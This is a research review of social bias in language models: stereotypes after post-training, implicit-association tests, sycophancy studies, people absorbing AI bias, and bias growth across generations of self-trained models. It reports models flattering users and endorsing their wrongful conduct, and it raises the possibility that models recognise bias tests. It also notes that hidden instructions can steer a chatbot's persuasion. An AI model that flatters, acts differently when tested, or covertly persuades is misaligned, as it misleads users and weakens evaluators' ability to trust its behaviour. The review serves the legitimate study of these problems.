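The audit rules out simple word counts as the explanation, but the fine-tuning data could still be responsible. The occupation counts came from a classifier applied to the users' requests, while developers usually train a model to produce only the answers. Those answers could contain many stories about women, which may influence the model's fiction far more than their share of the words suggests. Counting the characters in those stories, or fine-tuning the model again without them, would be a much better test.

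Post-training also changed how much the stories varied in content when the prompt stated the worker's gender. In the base model, stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than stories about men. Post-training made the men's stories 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied, depending on the stage. Women's stories gained 0.27 after fine-tuning and showed no significant gain over the base model after DPO or RLVR. As a result, men's stories became about half a standard deviation more varied than women's. The assistant wrote about women more often when the prompt didn't specify a gender, but its stories were more uniform when it was told to write about a woman than when it was told to write about a man.

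Occupation had a much larger effect than gender on how favourably a story portrayed its subject. Stories portrayed teachers most favourably and mechanics least favourably, and the gap between them was about ten times the gap between women and men in the base model. A bias audit limited to gender would miss the occupation gap.

### When correction overshoots

OLMo 3 portrayed workers as women more often than official statistics on the 2025 US workforce would suggest in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap widened at each stage of post-training. It still portrayed carpenters and mechanics as women less often than those statistics indicate.

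"Correction" is a misleading word for part of this, because OLMo 3's base model already overrepresented women relative to labour statistics in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations. The first OLMo's base model leaned towards men. The reason for the reversal is unclear, since the corpora and the prompts both differ, and only the OLMo 3 prompt invited the model to choose a gender. Gadhia and colleagues did not measure OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so their results can't show whether the base model amplified a lean towards women or inherited one.

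Labour statistics are not necessarily the right target for fiction, and the study treats them only as a reference point. Overshooting is more serious in decisions such as hiring, where favouring women disadvantages equally qualified men. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark called JobFair as a sign that post-training can over-compensate. In that benchmark, commercial models ranking résumés consistently favoured women in several industries.

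### Bias that direct questions miss

An assistant may reject a stereotype when a user asks about it directly but still act on it when the question is indirect. In an early example, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues examined how models judge people by their dialect when race is not mentioned. The paper is one of several studies suggesting that post-training changes how models express bias without removing the underlying associations.

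GPT-4 passed the usual direct tests. On ambiguous BBQ questions, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, then gave GPT-4 and seven other assistants from 2023 and 2024 an indirect test modelled on the Implicit Association Test. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. For gender and careers, the score is:

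score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A model that follows the stereotype every time scores 1, one that reverses it every time scores −1, and an even split scores 0. If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia gets three of seven family words, the score is 0.86 + 0.43 − 1 = 0.29.

The eight models never refused this test, and overall their answers showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one answer, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

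The scores may look more extreme than the associations behind them. The prompt forces a choice for every word, so a slight lean produces the maximum score if the model applies it every time. Larger models tended to score higher, perhaps because they sort the list more consistently. Bai and colleagues suggest instead that post-training erased some associations from the smaller models but not from the larger ones. They tested only models that had already been post-trained, so their results show that bias remains after post-training but not how much post-training removed.

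Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which allows a different kind of test. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens in those steps, much as psychologists time people's responses. In one condition, they instructed the model to file men's names under "career" and women's under "family". In the other, they reversed the rule. The model then had to file a single name, such as Steve.

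Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) usually wrote longer reasoning when the rule went against the stereotype. For o3-mini, the average difference was 53%. On the race and gender tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote more when the rule agreed with the stereotype. Nearly all refusals came on the race tests. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% came when the rule went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule agreed with it. Post-training can thus make a model resist rules that go against a stereotype or rules that agree with it.

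Longer reasoning is weak evidence of prejudice. All five models also wrote more when the prompt told them to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The test detects associations that make a rule seem odd, and a model can reason at greater length about an odd rule and still sort every name correctly.

### Reasoning lowers some scores

If implicit bias resembles a quick association, a model that reasons first might show less of it. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word-list test to four model families with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each.

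| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most convincing because it compares the same model with and without reasoning, and the score fell by more than two thirds with reasoning on. The OpenAI comparison is between two different models, so the drop may have other causes. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers told it to think step by step. Gemini had one, but its score barely changed, so reasoning alone does not guarantee an improvement.

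Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near bad and good things respectively. Reasoning made no significant difference here in any of the models. Among the social stereotypes, reasoning had the largest effect on those linking race to guilt and gender to careers, and almost none on those about skin tone or weight. The most likely explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply rules about prejudice that it learned in post-training, and that the model applies them where the prejudice is easy to recognise.

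A model might also recognise the test. If later Claude models recognise the word list, part of their improvement may not carry over to ordinary requests. The evidence for this is indirect. In Lee and Lai's study, "IAT", the abbreviation for the Implicit Association Test, appeared in 16% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recorded reasoning but only seven times in DeepSeek-R1's. Recognition did not explain Claude's behaviour in that experiment, because Claude mentioned the test more often when the rule went against the stereotype but wrote longer reasoning when the rule agreed with it. Apsel and Jones did not examine their models' written reasoning, which would be the obvious way to check whether they recognised the word list.

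### From test scores to decisions

These tests matter mainly if they predict how a model treats people. Bai and colleagues wrote decision tasks to match their word lists. In one, the model described a young couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. In another task, it tended to recommend a white candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. Across the eight models, decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word lists.

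GPT-4 was more likely to make discriminatory decisions when its word-list score was higher. Moving from a neutral score of 0 to the maximum of 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so it may have given Ben the management workshop because it had just put his name next to the office words. The decision task also closely resembled the word lists, a limit that Bai and colleagues acknowledge. To show that the test predicts real decisions, researchers would need to compare models' word-list scores with their decisions in separate conversations on unrelated material, such as actual job applications.

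GPT-4's bias also depended on the form of the decision. It was stronger when the model had to divide a science place and a humanities place between a woman and a man than when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. In the yes-or-no format, GPT-4 mostly said that women should study science, though slightly less often than it said they should study the humanities. An employer might therefore get fairer results by having a model assess each application separately, although the experiment did not test real applications. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute to the problem, because it also trains models on choices between two options.

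### Stereotypes in longer writing

Sun (2026) notes in *From Language to Country to Valence* that short tests with fixed answers may not predict how a model behaves in longer responses. Writing medical case descriptions is a more realistic task, since teachers might use them to train doctors. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions covering 18 conditions, then compared the patients in them with published US figures.

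Both models greatly over-represented Black patients. In the median condition, o3-mini overstated their share by 44 percentage points relative to the published figure, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. An earlier study found a 15-point overstatement for GPT-4, which does not reason before answering. Reasoning therefore did not prevent the distortion and may have made it worse, though the GPT-4 figure comes from older tests with somewhat different prompts. Both models also exaggerated the majority gender's share for each disease, which is amplification relative to the real patient population.

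This finding seems to conflict with the lower word-list scores of reasoning models, but the two tasks lead to different reasoning. A list that pairs "Black" with "guilty" is easy to recognise as prejudice, whereas a patient's race in a case description can look like relevant medical knowledge. In a sample of 20 descriptions, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choices in its reasoning with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but gave no numbers. If a disease is somewhat more common in one group and the model picks the typical patient each time, each description will be plausible, but nearly all of them will feature that group, which overstates its share of patients.

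Language models can also produce strong stereotypes when asked to predict what a group thinks. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Americans what they saw in inkblots and abstract paintings. Two classifiers identified whether the answers came from Republicans or Democrats 46% and 49% of the time, no better than chance. Other participants read a false statement that research had found party differences, then guessed what members of each party would see. The classifiers identified the party from these guesses 57% and 65% of the time. For guesses by GPT-4o mini, the figures were 84% and 90%, so the model exaggerated party differences much more than people did. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and asked about ambiguous pictures, not political opinions.

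### What 23 models have in common

The widest survey of recent assistants is Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*. It collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the rest to the model. Software then extracted the character's other characteristics and looked for unusually frequent combinations, using a ratio called lift:

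lift = share of characters with trait b among those with trait a / share of all characters with trait b

The study found 1,580 combinations that were statistically significant and occurred at least twice as often as expected by chance (a lift of at least 2). In the UK, 247 people rated them for harm. Many were harmless, such as older characters being retired, but every model produced 20 to 45 combinations that the typical rater considered harmful stereotypes. A quarter of the harmful ones appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance.

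Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral tended to produce somewhat fewer harmful combinations than those from Google and Alibaba, but the differences between providers were not statistically conclusive. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the overlap to similar pretraining data and post-training methods. The survey included no base models, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. It also does not measure amplification relative to the corpus or the world, because lift compares a group only with the other characters in the same model's stories.

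Six of the seven authors work at Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. The team released its stories and code, so others can check the counts. It had outside raters judge harm, although a panel from one country may miss stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

About half of the harmful combinations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten prompt languages. In English, models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Some stereotypes appeared in every language, including the link between administrative work and women. A developer who tests and corrects a model only in English could therefore miss many of the harmful combinations it produces in other languages.

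Telling the models to avoid stereotypical portrayals reduced the number of harmful combinations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

The models could often recognise the harm when asked. Their average ratings of the 1,580 combinations broadly agreed with people's (a rank correlation of 0.62), but they rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. Education and income were also among the characteristics that appeared most often in the harmful combinations. This pattern suggests that post-training has concentrated on the kinds of prejudice that researchers have studied most. If developers use models in place of human raters, a model that underrates the harm of stereotypes about poor people may mark stories containing them as the better answers.

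## How conversation with a model changes what people already believe

The stereotypes that remain after post-training matter mainly because they affect the people who read a model's answers. Measuring that effect means comparing what each person believes afterward with what they believed before.

A simple way to picture the effect is to suppose that a user moves a fraction w of the way from their own belief to the model's answer. Then

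error afterwards = (1 − w) × user's earlier error + w × model's error

where overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative. If both err in the same direction, the user gains from a model that is closer to the truth and loses from one that is further away. If they err in opposite directions, even a worse model can help. Suppose women hold 50% of the posts in an occupation, a user guesses 40%, and a model's stories put the figure at 65%. The model is further off than the user, but a user who moves a third of the way towards it ends up at about 48%.

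The formula assumes that the model's answer is fixed, but often it isn't. A sycophantic model adjusts its answer to fit what the user already believes, and the user may then leave the conversation more confident in that belief.

### Stating a belief and asking for support

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) measured how far models adjust to a user's opinion. They gave six models 160 prompts, ten times each. Every prompt began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half of the prompts also asked the model to focus on reasons either for or against the user's view.

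Each belief appeared alongside its opposite. A model that ignored the user and always gave the same verdict on abortion or gravity would therefore side with the user half the time and comply with half of the requests. Rates above 50% indicate that the user influenced the model. The table gives the results for seven of the ten topics.

| Topic | Followed a request to support or challenge | Agreed with a belief the user merely stated |
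|---|---|---|
| Whether the French Revolution harmed society | 84% | 43% |
| Whether to forbid free speech | 81% | 56% |
| Abortion | 79% | 51% |
| Whether the Second World War was justified | 77% | 57% |
| Angles of a triangle | 75% | 49% |
| Gravity | 68% | 48% |
| Human causes of climate change | 63% | 54% |

Stating a belief changed the answers very little. Across all ten topics, agreement ranged from 43% to 57%, and it was significantly above half for only four of them. Requests had a much larger effect, even on factual topics, with compliance between 63% and 84%. Compliance was 75% for triangles, so if the models complied with every request for the right answer, they also complied with half of the requests for a wrong one. Some of those answers may be defensible, because models sometimes justified them with spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle do not add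 up to 180 degrees.

It can be reasonable for a model to give only supporting reasons when asked, for example to someone preparing for a debate. But these prompts also asked for a verdict, and the models gave the one that matched the request. A user who asks for supporting reasons and then reads "yes" could easily take that as an independent opinion.

The effect of a stated belief is weak, but slightly stronger than the table suggests, because Adas and colleagues counted answers that took no side as failures to agree. On abortion, these made up about a tenth of the answers. Among the answers that took a side, 56% matched the user's belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 59% of requests and Gemini 3 Pro followed 84%. Only Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-5 Nano agreed with stated beliefs significantly more than half the time. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning lowered some stereotype scores, but in the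 tests by Adas and colleagues, a high reasoning setting gave nearly the same results as a medium one.

Older models show a similar pattern with errors of reasoning, such as underestimating how long a project will take. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) compared eight models' answers after no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that displayed a particular bias. The neutral message strengthened the biases of seven models. In five of the eight, biases were weaker after the biased message than after the neutral one. A message showing one kind of bias was no more likely to produce that kind than any other.

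People may also build an assumption into a question instead of stating an opinion. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine openly available models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one example, a user wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct legal category is "courts", but some versions ask whether this is a consumer question, or first mention the user's dissatisfaction with the shop. A model could have good average accuracy and still almost never get every version of a case right. This standard is harsh because each yes-or-no case had at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only about 6% of cases. Users still face a real risk, because they normally ask a question once, in wording that reflects what they already assume.

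### Advice about the user's own conduct

Models side with users far more when the question is whether the user has behaved well. The largest study of this is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and found that, on average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-4o.

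Cheng and colleagues took some of their prompts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the community had decided against the writer, the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51% of the time. The human rate is 0% because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, but they report that the finding holds when paid online workers do the judging. When the models took a clear position on a set of harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

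These figures don't necessarily contradict the weak effect of stated beliefs, because the two studies measure different things. Adas and colleagues measured whether an answer changes when the user's belief is reversed. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model approves, so a model could score highly by approving of nearly everyone, without adapting to individual users. Personal conflicts also have no textbook answer that could keep a model's response from shifting, as questions about gravity do. The user supplies all the facts, although the Reddit readers who condemned the writers had the same one-sided accounts.

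Approval of this kind affects what people think of themselves. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their conduct. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger, at up to 2.04 and 1.45 points, in experiments where people only imagined the conflict and read a single reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 50% of the letters apologised or admitted fault after endorsing replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

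The experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery strengthening a belief and how much from criticism weakening it. If most of it came from criticism, the same data would be evidence that chatbots can correct people. Either way, a user with a mistaken view of a quarrel does better with the critical chatbot, but the tests of existing models suggest that users often get a flattering one.

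Users also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot. Preference training that uses such ratings would reward sycophancy and could magnify it, just as it can magnify raters' slight bias towards one gender.

### When an exaggerating chatbot makes people more accurate

A chatbot with a stereotyped view of a group can still correct people whose own view is less accurate. The best evidence comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. In one study, 500 people estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly shopping, before and after spending ten minutes asking a chatbot how that party thinks about environmental policy. The chatbot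 was GPT-4o, briefly instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party.

The chatbot playing a Republican understated Republican support for green products, scoring 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. But Democrats had guessed so low that their guesses implied the average Republican opposed such products. The table shows the errors and gains in standard deviations of different quantities, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

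| | Error of people's own guesses | Error of the chatbot | Gain in accuracy after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats judging Republicans | 1.49 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Republicans judging Democrats | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Democrats are the simple case in the formula because they and the chatbot both underestimated Republicans, and the chatbot was closer to the truth. Any move towards the chatbot therefore made their beliefs more accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner to help.

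That conclusion does not explain why Republicans became more accurate after talking with a chatbot that was further off than they were. The chatbot overstated Democrats' support for green products, and Republicans may have understated it. If so, moving less than about 60% of the way toward the chatbot's estimate would have made them more accurate. The Republicans' average error could also have been small because large individual errors in both directions cancelled out. Or the conversation may have contributed little to the improvement. This study had no control group, and people sometimes improve an estimate just by making it again, so the accuracy gains are less certain than the study's other findings.

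The correction also depends on the topic. In the inkblot experiment, GPT-4o mini exaggerated party differences more than people did, so a user who trusted the model would have moved further from the truth.

As accuracy improved, the 500 participants' warmth towards the other party also rose, by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate experiment with 679 Democrats did have control groups. Those who talked to a chatbot playing a Republican rated Republicans at 29.2. The rating was 17.0 among those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who played Space Invaders, so chatting with a machine doesn't produce the effect by itself.

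The conversations also changed what people did. In one experiment, 1,069 participants chatted for five minutes, either about immigration with a chatbot playing a member of the other party or about cats and dogs. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes. After the immigration chat, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% after the chat about cats and dogs. The increase was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, though the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance.

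Most of the added warmth did not last. In a study of 1,104 Democrats, the chatbot immediately raised warmth by 9.75 points compared with the cats-and-dogs group, but a week later the gap was about one point and no longer statistically significant. An analysis of participants' rank order, which is better suited to the many ratings near zero, suggests that about a fifth of the effect survived. Repeated conversations might have more effect, and people may be willing to have them. In another of the five studies, participants would reflect on their death for almost ten minutes to avoid a three-minute talk with a human opponent, but for only five minutes to avoid a talk with a chatbot.

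Information seems to explain more of the change than friendliness. People whose estimates changed more during the conversation also warmed more. When a language model scored the transcripts, the political chatbots differed from the cats-and-dogs ones mostly in how often they contradicted stereotypes. That difference is partly due to the topics, since a conversation about pets gives a chatbot little chance to contradict stereotypes about Republicans.

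### Instructing a model to persuade

Participants in those studies set out to learn what the other side thinks, but a chatbot can also follow hidden instructions to argue with users. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. After three rounds of conversation, belief in the theory fell by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in a control group, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

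This effect lasted far longer than the warmth towards political opponents. One likely reason is that a conspiracy theory makes specific claims, and people can keep using a good rebuttal if they remember it, whereas daily news can keep changing how they feel about the other party. However, the average participant kept most of the belief. The experiment also tested a model instructed to disagree, so it does not show that an ordinary chatbot would challenge a conspiracy theory unprompted.

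Prejudice against a group may be harder to change than belief in a particular claim. Jeboda and colleagues had 658 White American adults discuss Latin American immigrants with GPT-4o for five rounds. They instructed the model to present the immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as culturally separate. A control group talked about technology. The first two framings made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, and those people were also more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. But the conversations had no significant direct effect on behaviour or on beliefs about the value of diversity.

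The condition that stressed cultural separation shows that the same model can argue either way. Jeboda and colleagues cite 2025 research in which language models were at least as persuasive as humans with both left-leaning and right-leaning messages. The direction of the influence therefore depends on who writes the model's instructions, which the user may not be able to see.

### Biases that people pick up

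People can also absorb a bias from a system that never argues for it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) began with a slight human bias. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their judgements gave that answer for 65% of new groups.

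The classifier amplified the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it gave the more common answer, "more sad", every time, as happened with the blurred photographs of people cooking.

New participants then judged faces alongside the classifier. On each trial they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they gave that as their initial answer 56% of the time on average, and 61% in the last of six blocks. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not drift significantly.

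Both the answers and what participants were told about their source contributed to this. The human answers were less biased than the classifier's, so participants had less bias to absorb. Participants also drifted less when the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, reaching 55% by the last block, so calling the source AI made its bias more influential. They drifted to about the same level when the researchers presented human answers as a machine's.

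An accurate system had the opposite effect in a second task, where people estimated the percentage of moving dots that were heading right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, which corresponds to a w of 0.08. This small influence grew in a longer version of the experiment, where people used only the biased algorithm.

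Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype, using Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When they asked it for financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men, although men of any race make up only 44.3% of American financial managers. A hundred participants repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black). They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. The pictures thus amplified what participants already believed, but none of the systems in these experiments was a chatbot. A chatbot can give reasons and answer objections, which might make it more influential or easier to challenge.

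People can keep a bias learned this way after they stop using the system. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. In the simplest version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. Some participants saw labels that supposedly came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of 60 images but always wrong for those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The table shows how often people misjudged that type of image in the second and third experiments.

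| | With the AI's labels | Same people afterwards, without labels | People with no earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |

The task was easy, as the last column shows, so the labels caused most of the errors. People also showed the same bias on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen labelled. Practice did not protect people from the labels' influence. In the third experiment, a group that first worked alone got 7% of the misleading images wrong, then 37% once the labels appeared.

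### Whether users notice the error

In the second experiment, 58% of the participants who saw the AI's labels reported noticing errors, and in the third, 81% of participants did. But people can know that a source is sometimes wrong without knowing which answers to reject, and when checking takes effort, it is reasonable to follow labels that are right five times out of six.

People are also poor judges of how much a system affects them. In the dot experiment, participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but flattery changed their view of the conflict just as much. Some described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Labeling a text as machine-made is therefore unlikely to protect readers from its influence.

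A specific warning about errors may work better than a general label, because it gives people a reason to check the answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports that such warnings reduce how much of a system's bias people take on.

People resist a suggestion most readily when it breaks a rule they already hold. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026) divided 160 participants into four groups. Three groups chatted with a disabled character whose lines came from a language model. One of these received private suggestions for replies that were prejudiced against disabled people, another received inclusive suggestions, and the third received none. The fourth group only read about the subject. Many participants rejected the prejudiced suggestions as inappropriate, while those given inclusive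 ones tended to use them as a guide. The prejudiced suggestions made participants better at telling prejudiced scenes from neutral ones, though these participants also judged scenes more negatively overall.

The stereotypes that survive post-training are rarely as easy to recognise as an insulting reply. One story about a male carpenter doesn't look wrong, because the skew appears only across many stories. A single recommendation to reject a job applicant can seem just as reasonable. Biased advice therefore resembles the cell images more than the prejudiced coaching, but it is harder to check because a recruiter usually has no correct answer to compare it with.

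It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to professionals. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the Harvard dermatologist Joseph Kvedar noted that Vicente and Matute tested neither trained clinicians nor real diagnostic software, so their study has very limited implications for doctors. Some evidence suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from biased recommendations. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on responses to mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, while people who decided without the recommendations showed no bias. The 2026 paper on warnings cites a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

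None of these experiments involved hiring. To find out whether a screening program has changed how recruiters judge candidates, an employer would have to compare the decisions recruiters made unaided before and after using it. Checking only the program's recommendations would miss any bias that the recruiters now apply on their own.

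## How models learn from their own text and decisions

Developers train language models on web text, some of which earlier models wrote, and on examples they generate with models. A skew in one model's output can therefore enter the next model's training data. A model's earlier decisions can also skew its later ones without new training, because the model receives results only for the options it chose and may generalise from them to whole groups.

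### A formula for repeated training

A simple formula describes the first loop. It is an illustration, not a fit to data:

next skew = k × [(1 − a) × human skew + a × current skew]

Skew here means the distance from an even split in percentage points, so a corpus in which 60% of engineers are men has a skew of 10. The share of synthetic text in the new corpus is a, and k is the factor by which one round of training exaggerates whatever the corpus contains. If a and k stay the same and k × a is below 1, the skew settles at

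limit = k × (1 − a) × human skew / (1 − k × a)

The table gives this limit for a human skew of 10 points.

| Share of synthetic text (a) | k = 1.1 | k = 1 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 | 0 |

With k at 1.1, a single round on purely human text adds one point to the skew. If four fifths of the text is synthetic (a = 0.8), the skew levels off near 18 points, or about 68% men. It takes about 18 rounds, each producing a new model, to cover nine tenths of the distance to that limit. Once k × a reaches 1, at about 91% synthetic text, there is no stable limit, and the skew grows until every engineer in the text is a man.

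In this formula, synthetic text compounds whatever effect training has on a skew. It does no harm by itself, because a training process that slightly weakens a skew would weaken it further with each round.

Fresh human text lowers a, which brings the limit down from 18 towards 11, but not below 11 while k stays at 1.1. A filter that removes synthetic text also lowers a, and one that discards the surplus of male engineers lowers k. But a filter raises k if the developer keeps only the texts that raters like best and the raters slightly prefer the typical case.

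Some models shift every group in the same direction instead of widening existing differences, as OLMo 7B largely did. If each round adds a fixed shift c, and a is the share of synthetic text, the skew approaches human skew + c / (1 − a). With 80% synthetic text, a shift of 3 points towards women per round would eventually turn a 10-point skew towards men into a 5-point skew towards women.

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares the evolution of language models to that of human culture, which cognitive scientists study through iterated learning experiments. In these experiments, each person learns from what the previous person produced, and small individual biases can add up along the chain.

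### Ten generations of political news

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output, starting from American political news. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024). The 1,518 real articles came in equal thirds from outlets that the ratings organisation AllSides places on the left, in the centre and on the right. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to get generation 0, had it write 1,518 new articles, trained generation 1 on those, and continued to generation 10. A separate classifier then labelled the political leaning of each article.

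| Text | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| Real articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 | 53.7% |
| Generation 6 (the peak) | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with some real articles in every round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier text in every round | 42.7% |

Training on balanced articles made GPT-2 less balanced, which the formula does not predict. From generation 0 to generation 6, the right-leaning share's excess over one third grew by a factor of about 1.09 per round, close to the 1.1 in the illustration. The centre-leaning share stayed near 35%, so almost all of the growth replaced left-leaning articles. The skew levelled off after generation 6, although it would have kept rising with a constant k and only synthetic text. It may have levelled off because GPT-2 wrote every synthetic article by continuing passages from the real ones, so human text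 still had some influence on each round.

Two features of the experiment may have inflated the growth. GPT-2 generated its articles deterministically, which can strengthen a political lean. The articles also became largely incoherent by generation 10. The classifier scored 0.92 out of 1 for accuracy across the three labels on human-written news, but it had not been trained to judge the politics of repetitive fragments.

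Wang and colleagues tested three remedies. In the first, they trained each generation for 25 passes through the data instead of five and removed a setting that discourages memorisation, hoping that a model that copies its text more closely would distort it less. This slowed the growth in early generations but not in later ones, and quality fell even further. Adding a random tenth of the real articles back to each round worked much better, as did training each generation on the real articles and all earlier synthetic ones. With either of these two remedies, the final generation produced fewer right-leaning articles than generation 0. The formula predicts only a small fall from a tenth of real text, so k probably changed too, perhaps because the model's writing stayed coherent.

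### Whether bias and loss of quality are separate problems

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models are repeatedly trained on model output. Its main cause is sampling error. If a model that writes about men 60% of the time produces 100 stories, chance alone might give 55 or 65 about men, and the next model learns that figure. Over many rounds, rare cases disappear by chance. A skew can also grow without any randomness, as it does in the formula. The published version of the GPT-2 study supports this with statistical simulations in which bias intensifies without sampling error, while the preprint offered only an informal argument.

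The abstract of the published version also states that bias keeps growing even when developers prevent collapse. In the preprint, this happened in only one of two set-ups. In the set-up with balanced articles, adding real text reduced both collapse and bias growth. In the other, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 only on centre-leaning articles. Adding some real articles back in each round kept the writing coherent, but the centre-leaning share still rose from 72.9% in generation 0 to 88.2% in generation 10.

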